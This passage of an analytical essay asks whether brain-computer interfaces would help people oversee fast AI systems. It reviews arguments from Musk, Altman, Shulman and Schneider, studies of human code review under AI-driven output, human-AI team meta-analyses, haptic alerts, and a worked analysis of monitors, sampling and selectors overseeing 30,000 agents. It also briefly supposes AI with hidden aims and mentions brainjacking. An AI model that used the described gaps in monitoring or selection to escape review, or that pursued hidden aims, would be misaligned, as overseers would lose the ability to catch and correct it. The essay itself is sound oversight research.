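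Even the saving in time is limited. Suppose the manager takes 15 seconds to read the agent's 60-word request, 20 seconds to think, and two seconds to give a five-word answer. An interface that cut the reading and speaking to nothing would shorten the exchange from 37 seconds to 20. It would make a difference only if the agent had to act between 20 and 37 seconds after asking, because she would be too late for a shorter deadline either way and could meet a longer one with a screen and her voice. The company could also set the agent to wait for her, but waiting can be expensive if competitors' agents don't wait. A faster link would be most useful in that situation.

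### The case for a closer link

Musk claims less for the idea than his remark about talking to a tree suggests. In 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Neuralink "may help with AI safety" but that he wouldn't call it a panacea (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He compared people to a houseplant whose owner would like to make it happy but can't, because it communicates so little. In this comparison, the AI is willing to serve people and lacks only information about what they want, so more bandwidth would help. Bandwidth would do much less about an AI with aims of its own, the danger Musk meant when he talked about gorillas in shrinking habitats.

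He also wants to reduce delay. He said a phone's biggest problem is working out what its owner wants, with "an eternity between every keystroke" from the computer's point of view. He thought people's output could rise a thousandfold to a millionfold, and that Neuralink might reach a megabit per second in five years. Reaching that rate from Noland Arbaugh's score of nearly 10 bits per second in 2024 would require a tenfold gain every year. The record rose 19% over the first two years.

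Musk also hopes that a faster interface would let people express their wishes more fully. He described speech as lossy compression, in which the speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and hopes that the listener reconstructs something similar. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) similarly justifies funding that company on the grounds that technology becomes more useful each time people gain "a more direct way to express intent". Both arguments are right up to a point, because an AI that knows nothing else about a person can learn only as much as the person's message contains.

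People can already send long messages. An hour of dictation at 13 bits per second carries about 47,000 bits, but hardly anyone gives an assistant an hour of instructions. Most people haven't worked out what they want in that much detail. Musk conceded that having to compress an idea may be healthy, because it forces people to find what matters most. He expected people with faster links to become more verbose, much as programmers with plenty of memory now write "Hello world" apps that take up several megabytes.

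Musk's idea of AI as a layer of the self doesn't depend on speed. He divided the brain into the limbic system, which supplies drives such as hunger and lust, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. He argued that the cortex is much smarter but spends most of its effort satisfying the limbic system's drives. An AI could be a third layer that serves the other two, with people as its source of will. Neuroscientists consider this picture of the brain too simple, but it shows how something less intelligent might direct something more intelligent.

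But the limbic system directs the cortex because the two evolved together in one body and the cortex learns from rewards that older regions help to supply, not because they communicate quickly. An AI gets its aims from its training, and a faster interface would not change them. The cortex also doesn't always follow the limbic system. People diet despite being hungry, and later in the same interview Musk described one of his own engineering rules as "a cortical override to a limbic instinct".

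In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that people will eventually build machines smarter than themselves, and that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He therefore thought a merge was probably the best case, because it could produce "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he guessed, people would be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

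This argument depends on the members of the team caring about one another, and a closer connection doesn't guarantee that. Colleagues who share an office and talk all day can still be rivals. The essay also doesn't favour one kind of interface. Altman said the merge might mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He believed it had already begun, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. In all of these examples, the machine influences the person. In 2025 Altman still expected the merge to be gradual, writing that it "happens slowly", as TechRadar reported.

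On access, Musk argues that symbiosis would keep governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence. But an implant can connect users to an AI they don't own. Neuralink's demonstration used Grok, made by another of Musk's companies, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. If the same few companies own the AI and the interface, a closer link could make customers more dependent on them. In *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), the philosophers Cody Turner and Susan Schneider raise the possibility that companies or governments could hack people's implants or cut off access to them. Lawmakers could require every interface to work with any AI the user chooses, including one that runs at home. That would help, but the protection would come from the law rather than the implant, and the same law could protect wristband users just as well.

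Researchers who build interfaces make a narrower case. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, from January 2026, quotes several founders of Merge Labs. Mikhail Shapiro said the company wants to reach many more neurons with a less invasive device, so that many more people can benefit. Sumner Norman called the brain "the everything interface" and said that restoring lost functions and adding new ones lie on a continuum. Alex Blania, an entrepreneur, said that such a device was as important as AGI (AI that can do most things as well as people) because it would help people be more creative and understand more. All of them have a commercial interest, and none of them argued that the device would keep people in control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* does make that argument, saying it is hard to imagine people keeping their collective grasp on the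 world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". Even if people do need such a fusion, it might not work.

### A bonobo with an implant

Critics of Musk's plan sometimes cite Bostrom's chapter on brain interfaces. According to *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an online post that collects arguments on both sides, the chapter is about using interfaces to build a superintelligence and doesn't cover whether they would make one easier to control.

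The neurologist Mijail Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, makes an objection that does bear on control. He argues that bonobos' eyes, ears, hands and vocal tracts have about the same input and output capacity as people's, and that the difference lies inside the brain, for example in people's more elaborate prefrontal cortex and language circuits. So "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo". He compares a faster interface to extra USB ports, which don't change a computer's processor. In the payment example, the manager would understand the data no better if it reached her faster.

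The best reply is that computers do gain processing power through their ports when people plug in another processor. A person with pencil and paper can multiply numbers too large to multiply in their head. Supporters of merging want the AI to be the extra processor, and a bonobo with that kind of link might do very well. The AI could learn which fruit the bonobo likes and bring it some every day, but the bonobo would have no idea whether the AI was also selling the forest. Such a link could therefore serve a person well without solving the problem of oversight.

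A device that improved memory or attention might get around Serruya's objection, because judgement depends partly on how much a person can keep in mind. Turner and Schneider describe a University of Southern California laboratory developing an artificial hippocampus, a replacement for the brain region that forms new memories, for people with severe memory loss. Serruya thinks real augmentation would need extra circuits that are built like the brain's own and develop alongside it. If he is right, the companies now competing on electrode counts are working on the wrong thing, although his alternative is still a proposal.

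### Who confirms what the decoder reads

On the output side, Jiang notes that a decoder can pick up words the user never meant to send. He argues that a decoded signal becomes the person's own expression only when they have recognised, selected and authorised it. Law and ordinary life depend on this step, since people are responsible for what they say and agree to, not for every phrase that crosses their minds. Confirming takes attention and working memory, which handle little at a time, so better recording can leave the user with more to confirm.

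Suppose a decoder could turn someone's thoughts into text at 1,000 words a minute. The user would have to check the text before sending it, and people read at about 238 words a minute. The approved output therefore could not exceed roughly 20 bits per second, about one and a half times the speed of speech.

Jiang concedes that prediction can raise the real rate of communication, because software that guesses the next word correctly saves the user a selection. People also don't proofread their speech before they say it. Existing speech implants need no separate check, because the attempt to speak serves as confirmation. So the limit applies mainly to devices that read thoughts before the person has committed to them. Musk's plan needs such a device to go much faster than speech.

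Another way around the limit is for a person to approve a lot with one decision, as when signing a 40-page contract. If an AI offers eight plans and the person picks one, the choice carries three bits, however long the plans are. Those three bits may be very valuable if the plans differ in important ways and the person understands the differences. But the AI decided which eight plans to offer, which gives it a lot of influence over the outcome, just as writing a committee's agenda does.

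Prediction causes a similar problem. OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. The weaker the signal, the more the software has to fill in with its own predictions, just as Harrell's language model chose "bill" over "pill". A user can see when a single word is wrong, but may accept a reasonable guess at a whole plan without noticing that it was never their idea.

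### Influence in the other direction

A link that can stimulate the brain could let an AI steer the person. Musk told Fridman that Neuralink is "a generalized input-output device" that reads and generates electrical signals, and he suggested that triggering the right neuron could produce a particular scent. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, a 2026 essay on the website of MIT's college of computing, describes how a device could read a person's emotional state, deliver stimulation to change it, then read the result and adjust. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes far below the cortex, already uses this kind of feedback loop to treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers have begun to use it for depression. The controller can adjust the current in less than 10 milliseconds, so the patient cannot approve each change.

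The essay raises two further dangers. An attacker could break into an implant through its wireless connection and alter the stimulation, which security researchers call brainjacking. The controller could also go wrong without an attack, because software that keeps learning can drift from the behaviour doctors tested. Neither the patient nor the doctor can look inside it to see why.

Supporters of merging can reply that AI doesn't need electrodes to influence people. Altman's examples all work through a screen, and persuasive text can target a person's beliefs far more precisely than an electrical pulse can. A stimulator that lifts someone's mood can't make them favour a particular tax policy. But a reader knows where a message came from and can put the phone down or ask a friend about it, whereas a change in mood caused by an implant may feel like the person's own. The essay's claim that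 there are "no practical obstacles" between treating depression and nudging people is overstated, since the devices require surgery and careful tuning by clinicians, but the concern about undetectable influence is sound.

Designers can reduce the danger by building devices that record from the brain without stimulating it. Recording is enough to address Musk's main complaint, slow output. Where stimulation is necessary, the essay proposes that regulators set a safe range of voltages and frequencies in advance and require a clinical review whenever the device goes outside it. Doctors would also keep old versions of the software so they could return to one that worked. These measures would make treatment safer, but they would also rule out much of what people mean by merging, because an AI that acts as a layer of the self has to send information to the brain as well as receive it.

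### The person as a formality

Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, thinks the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for no more than a few weeks or months. After that, he expects AI to have improved so much, and human brains so little, that a human-AI hybrid would in effect be an AI system. As an illustration, suppose a person and an AI each do half of the thinking at first. If the amount the AI does doubles every six months and the amount the person does stays the same, the person does a fifth of the thinking after one year, about 6% after two years and 0.1% after five.

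The best answer to Shulman is that people can do little of the thinking and still be in control, just as a taxi passenger decides where the car goes without driving it. Musk describes the same relationship when he calls people a source of will. It works as long as the person can tell a good result from a bad one. A passenger can see whether the taxi has brought them home, but someone who asks an AI to redesign a country's pension system may not find out for thirty years whether it did what they wanted.

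A faster interface also would not keep a person in control if their decisions had no effect. British monarchs read government papers and meet the prime minister regularly, so they usually get information in time. But no monarch has refused to approve a law since 1708, and getting information faster would not change that.

### Whether the merged being is the same person

In Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), Susan Schneider argues that after enough changes, the person who remains may not be the one who chose to merge. If so, the merged being might control the AI perfectly well, but the original person would no longer exist to control anything.

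Whether a person would survive merging with AI depends on what makes someone the same person. On the psychological continuity view, people survive as long as their memories, beliefs and personality carry on, so a chip is harmless if it preserves these. On brain-based materialism, a person is their brain and body, so replacing the brain with chips ends the person. On the no-self view, no lasting person exists in the first place. Schneider adds that if AI cannot be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness would end someone's life as a conscious being, whatever the chips could do.

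Many enthusiasts for merging hold a version of the psychological view called patternism. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists while the water changes. Schneider tests this view with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. After the scan, he is still on the machine and still dying, while the android leaves to live his life. Both have Jake's pattern, but they can't both be him. Schneider says that a patternist could add a rule that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that rule, Jake is the man on the scanner, and copying a mind does not save anyone.

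Schneider's objection is strongest against copying or replacing the brain, but an implant like Neuralink's leaves the brain in place and adds electrodes to it. She agrees that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", TNW (2019) reported. But she sees no principled place to draw the line, and thinks a limit of 15% replacement would be as arbitrary as one of 75%. She and Turner imagine a product called Merge that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years, without any single step seeming to the customer to go too far. They provisionally recommend avoiding devices that replace brain tissue, and prefer biological enhancements.

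Someone who accepts the psychological view could answer that a successor with the same memories and aims would be a good heir because it would want what the original person wanted. This works only if the aims stay the same, and an AI that did most of a person's thinking could change them over the years without replacing any neurons.

### How the routes compare

The table compares a peripheral device, a cortical implant and the approach Merge Labs is exploring, which combines ultrasound with added proteins. The entries about Merge Labs are inferences, because the company has said little about how its approach would work.

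| | Wristband | Cortical implant | Ultrasound and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Take it off | Another brain operation | Possibly never, if new genes stay in the neurons |
| What it can reveal | Commands to the muscles | Attempted movement and speech, or more if it reads other regions | Potentially activity across most of the brain |
| If an employer demands it | The worker can take it off at home | The worker keeps it after leaving the job | The worker may keep the genes for life |
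| Availability | In shops since 2025 | Clinical trials | No results in people |

To protect privacy, *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that, unless the patient agrees to more, commercial devices should read only from the motor cortex, where the brain tries to produce an action, and not from regions involved in memory or private thought. The devices would decode signals themselves and send out only the finished command. Users may also be able to protect themselves. In an experiment that decoded language from brain scans, participants could disrupt the decoding by thinking about something else. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information derived from it.

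The motor-region rule would protect people well, but it would also block the speed-up that Musk promises. To communicate with an AI much faster than they can speak, people would have to let the device read their plans before those plans become attempted movements, which means recording from more private regions of the brain.

Consent is harder to judge because people could be pressured into accepting a device without being forced. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told a TED audience in 2026 that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that people who held out would eventually give in, as they did with smartphones. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Musk calls merging optional,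 but it is optional only in a weak sense if people need it to keep a job. Schneider (2019) argues in *The Future of the Mind* that individuals and their culture, not AI companies, should decide the shape of the mind. This kind of pressure does much less harm on the peripheral route, because a worker who regrets a wristband can throw it away.

### Which arrives first

Even a perfect interface would come too late if AI outgrew human control before many people had one. In 2018 Musk told Axios that the technology for symbiosis was probably about a decade away. In 2024 he told Fridman that people might become something like cyborgs in 10 to 15 years, which moved his estimate from about 2028 to between 2034 and 2039. His condition that implants first prove safe in thousands of patients could delay it further.

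He agreed with Fridman that hundreds of millions of people could have Neuralinks within a couple of decades. Reaching 200 million in 20 years would take 10 million operations a year. Surgeons already do more cataract operations than that, but they had decades to make cataract surgery routine. Merge Labs would avoid cutting into brain tissue, but Core Memory reports that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $300,000 each, treating 200 million people would cost $60 trillion, or roughly half of the world's annual output. The price would surely fall, but Blania himself expects the work to take many years.

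Whether Musk's interface could spread before human-level AI arrives depends on which forecast of AI progress is right. Kurzweil, who has promoted merging for longer than Musk, predicted in a 2005 book that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029, according to Fortune (2026). Turner and Schneider cite a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2050, and a 90% chance by 2070. The interface would have a decade or more to spread if the researchers' median is right, but would arrive at least five years late if Kurzweil is. Both forecasts predate the systems that now write software and carry out long tasks, and those systems make the survey's median look too late.

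Kurzweil also expected capable AI to arrive before the interface. In the same book he predicted that people would merge with computers around 2045, so for 16 years they would have to manage increasingly capable AI without the link meant to help them do it.

Shulman concludes from this kind of timing that enhancement would have to help early, by improving people's decisions about the first powerful systems, such as how to make them safe. Far fewer people would need it, perhaps a few thousand researchers and officials, so the cost and the number of operations would matter much less. But those people can already see, speak and type. They would need better judgement, which no implant now in trials offers.

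## Studies of people supervising fast AI systems

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a brain implant or a learned sensory channel helps someone oversee an advanced AI. Neuralink's demonstration with a Grok agent comes closest, but it showed a participant giving an order and did not test oversight. The most relevant evidence comes from studies of people who supervise fast AI with ordinary screens and keyboards. These studies help show which of the four conditions for being in the loop fails first when the AI speeds up, and whether a faster link would fix it.

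Software companies are a good place to study how people supervise fast AI systems, because AI agents already write much of their code, a colleague is usually supposed to approve each change before it takes effect, and the tools record the time of every step.

### A company that doubled its output

Developers submit their work as pull requests, bundles of changes that colleagues review before someone merges them into the shared program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times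 as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

AI probably did not cause all of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of about 1.46 times. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, so other firms may well see smaller gains.

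The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The way the company checked code also changed.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
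| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

If people reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, they skipped about 11 of every 100. By April 2026, the company handled 310 pull requests for every 100 it had handled in early 2025, and people skipped about 99 of those 310. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

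He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, as did the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a fault before undoing it, and fewer people were looking for faults.

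For nearly a third of the changes, nobody except the author was involved, and the author had often left the writing to an AI. A manager might still reasonably call the result a success, since the AI reviewers seem to have kept things working.

### Where the review time goes

He and colleagues split the life of a pull request into three phases. Coding runs from the first saved change until the author opens the request, pickup from then until a person first responds, and review from that response until someone merges or closes it. They then compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size.

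| Phase | AI-written, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Coding | 3% shorter |
| Pickup | 15% longer |
| Review | 20% longer |
| Whole cycle | 22% longer |

Most of the extra delay therefore comes after a person starts reviewing. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers had more to discuss, not that the code needed more fixes.

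These hours are elapsed time, and a rough calculation suggests that reading was a small part of them. The slowest tenth of the pull requests that received written comments took 73 hours or more in 2026, counting from the first saved change. The median pull request in April 2026 had 61 changed lines. One ten times that size, at ten words a line, would have about 6,100 words, which takes 26 minutes to read at the speed of ordinary non-fiction. Code is harder to read, but even at a fifth of that speed it would take about two hours. The rest of the time goes to coding, waiting for someone to be free, working out whether the change is right, and discussing it. A faster interface could shorten the reading and some of the typing.

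The company's backlog cleared and its overall delay fell only because fewer pull requests went through careful review, which remained slower than before the surge.

Other studies of AI-written code fit this picture once they separate code that people examine from code that they let through. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were smaller in scope, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Such pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors who did not own the code than when they came from core members.

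AI developers show the same tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that has held steady since early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among the "fleet operators", who automate the most, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to 40% counting only repositories that stayed active throughout.

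### From writing code to releasing it

Reviewing is one of several steps between writing a program and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's speedup remains after those steps, using records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

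| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The researchers explain the difference by a weak link: each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, and neither can easily stand in for the other. They put the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one replaces the other, at 0.25. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows what that implies:

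Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is what AI helps to produce and H is human effort. Both start at 1, so output Y also starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI multiplies X by 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Even if X became infinite, output would rise by only 26%. But if X rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output rises by 127%.

That last figure makes anything that strengthens the human stage very valuable, which could encourage supporters of merging. But H includes judging, testing, coordinating and deciding what to release, and a faster link speeds up only the exchange of information. Demirer's advice, as reported by MIT Sloan, is to look at where people spend too much time "and see how AI can resolve that". The company that doubled its output did this with its AI reviewers. A firm under pressure will often find it cheaper to take people out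 of a slow step than to speed them up.

Demirer and colleagues published this as a working paper without peer review, and the developers they studied chose when to adopt the tools. Code review does not explain the whole shortfall. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use, so some of the extra software may have had no audience.

Two AI companies have published similar evidence about their own work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff now use 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

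The OpenAI figure shows that people still contribute something the agents lack, but not that bandwidth limited them. A 40-word correction takes only 15 seconds to say, and the person spends far longer noticing that the agent has gone wrong and working out what to tell it. The figure also comes from OpenAI's own AI classifier and covers only successes, so it leaves out cases in which someone should have stepped in but didn't.

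People are also checking in less often. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that in the longest sessions with its coding agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

### Whether people improve on the AI

Experiments on teams of people and AI test whether the two together do better than either alone, which is simpler than testing oversight. Researchers usually report the result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary, with a slight correction for small samples. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

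In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with AI that predicted or classified things. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the teams did worse on decisions and better when creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

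In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, few of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

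The second row for 2026 rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI on its own. Without the outliers, its value shrinks to −0.20 but is still negative. The experiments vary greatly, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage, so the exact sizes matter less than the signs, which agree across two generations of AI.

People added most when they and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call that finding exploratory, since they did not assign the arrangement themselves and tested many such factors. It still bears on Musk's picture of a person and an AI fused into one thinker, because the teams that did best had a clear boundary between person and AI.

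These averages could mislead anyone thinking about control, because they weight every task equally, while oversight is mostly about rare, serious errors. Suppose an AI pays 1,000 invoices, one of which is a £50,000 fraud. A manager checking its work catches the fraud but wrongly holds up ten genuine payments, costing £100 each. Her involvement leaves the company £49,000 better off, but a meta-analysis based on the number of correct decisions would count it as a loss, because accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99%.

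A supervisor needs to be able to tell when the AI is wrong, and there is some evidence about how people learn to do this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and linked better teamwork to giving people both the AI's explanations and feedback on how their decisions turned out. However, someone supervising an AI may wait months to find out that a decision was bad.

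### Touch alerts for pilots and drivers

Experiments on vibrating alerts come closest to testing Eagleman's route for supervising machines. Airliners have long shaken the control column to warn pilots of a stall, and since the 1990s researchers have tried using vibration to signal subtler events.

Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested vibration cues on pilots in a 1999 simulator study. Cockpit automation sometimes changes mode without a command from the crew, and pilots who are busy with other displays can miss the small visual indication. With a vibration to mark the change, pilots detected more of these events and responded faster than with the visual indication alone. The vibration didn't interfere with the visual tasks they were doing at the same time, so the skin did have spare capacity here.

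In a 2008 simulator study, J. J. Scott and Robert Gray found that drivers braked sooner for a slowing car ahead when a vibration warned them than when a light did. Gains of this kind are typically fractions of a second, but at 30 metres a second, a driver who brakes 0.3 seconds earlier travels 9 metres less before stopping.

The gain seems to come mainly from attention. In 2005, Cristy Ho, Hong Tan and Charles Spence had people watch a demanding display while a vibration on the stomach or back prompted them to check for a car approaching from in front or behind. In one experiment the vibration matched the car's direction 80% of the time. If both directions were equally likely, it gave 1 − H(0.8), or about 0.28 bits, of information about where the car was. In another experiment it matched only half the time, so it gave no information about the car's direction. People still responded faster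 when the two matched, because the vibration had drawn their attention that way.

Drivers can also respond to an alert without noticing the directional information in it. In a 2017 study, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues put 24 people in a simulated self-driving car and asked them to take over when a stationary vehicle blocked the road. The alert came through sound, a vibrating seat or both, and sometimes only from the left or the right. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner with sound and vibration together than with vibration alone, but they didn't brake or change lanes any sooner. Almost all of them passed on the left whichever side the alert came from, and most never realised that some alerts had a direction. Nobody had told them, so training might have helped.

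An alert like this could help someone supervise AI, as long as something else decides when to send it. Suppose one agent record in 10,000 contains a serious problem, and a detector catches 99% of these but also buzzes for 1% of the harmless records. In 10,000 records, it will buzz about once for a real problem and 100 times for harmless records. Even if the buzzes are easy to feel, the wearer will soon stop checking them because about 99 in 100 are false.

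### One reader and 30,000 agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Suppose each agent writes 100 words a minute, an invented but modest figure. Together they write 3 million. A person who reads 250 words a minute sees:

250 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.008%

At 250 words a minute, one person could read one word in 12,000 of the output. An interface ten times faster would raise that to one in 1,200, assuming the person could understand 2,500 words a minute. That is about 200 bits per second, well above any rate Zheng and Meister report. Reading everything would take 12,000 people at a time, or about 50,000 working 40-hour weeks to cover day and night. With the faster interface, full coverage would still take about 5,000 people.

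In practice, a supervisor would read summaries instead of everything the agents write. To fit all the agents' work into one person's reading, software would have to compress the text by a factor of 12,000. An agent that works for eight hours writes 48,000 words, so its summary would be four words long. The tenfold interface would allow 40 words, which is enough to mention that the agent changed a password, but only if the summarizing software rated that detail important enough to include.

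Random sampling avoids that dependence because the person reads excerpts selected by chance. A person could read 120 excerpts of 1,000 words in an eight-hour day. If a share q of all excerpts shows a problem, the probability that a random sample of n excerpts includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Excerpts with a problem | 120 excerpts a day | 1,200 excerpts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | over 99% |
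| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 11% |

Sampling finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. Faster reading helps with both, but ten readers using ordinary screens would do exactly as well as one using the interface, without surgery.

Companies use software to choose which cases people see when looking for rare faults. At Anthropic, a monitor passes or blocks every agent action before it happens, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than 1 billion decisions the company analysed in August. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If each of the 50 ran to 10,000 words, one reader could finish them in about 33 hours, so human reading speed is hardly the constraint at this stage. An interface that made reading ten times faster would cut this to about three hours, but the reader would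 catch no more faults unless the company also sent more cases.

When software selects what a person sees, the person's chance of catching a problem is the chance that the software selects it multiplied by the chance that the person recognises it. Suppose the software selects 60% of problems and the person recognises 90% of those, so that 54% are caught. A perfect link to a perfect reader would raise this to 60%. Software that selected 90% of problems would raise it to 81% with the same reader and screen. This arrangement relies mostly on the selector, and a person who sees only what it chooses cannot notice what it leaves out. If the selector is built on a similar model to the agents, it may miss the same things they do.

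People can check the selector by reading a random sample of the material it passed over. If they read 30,000 excerpts and find no problems, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 excerpts in that material contain a problem they would recognise. One reader would need 250 working days at 120 excerpts a day, or 25 at ten times that speed. Outsiders could also do the reading. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices.
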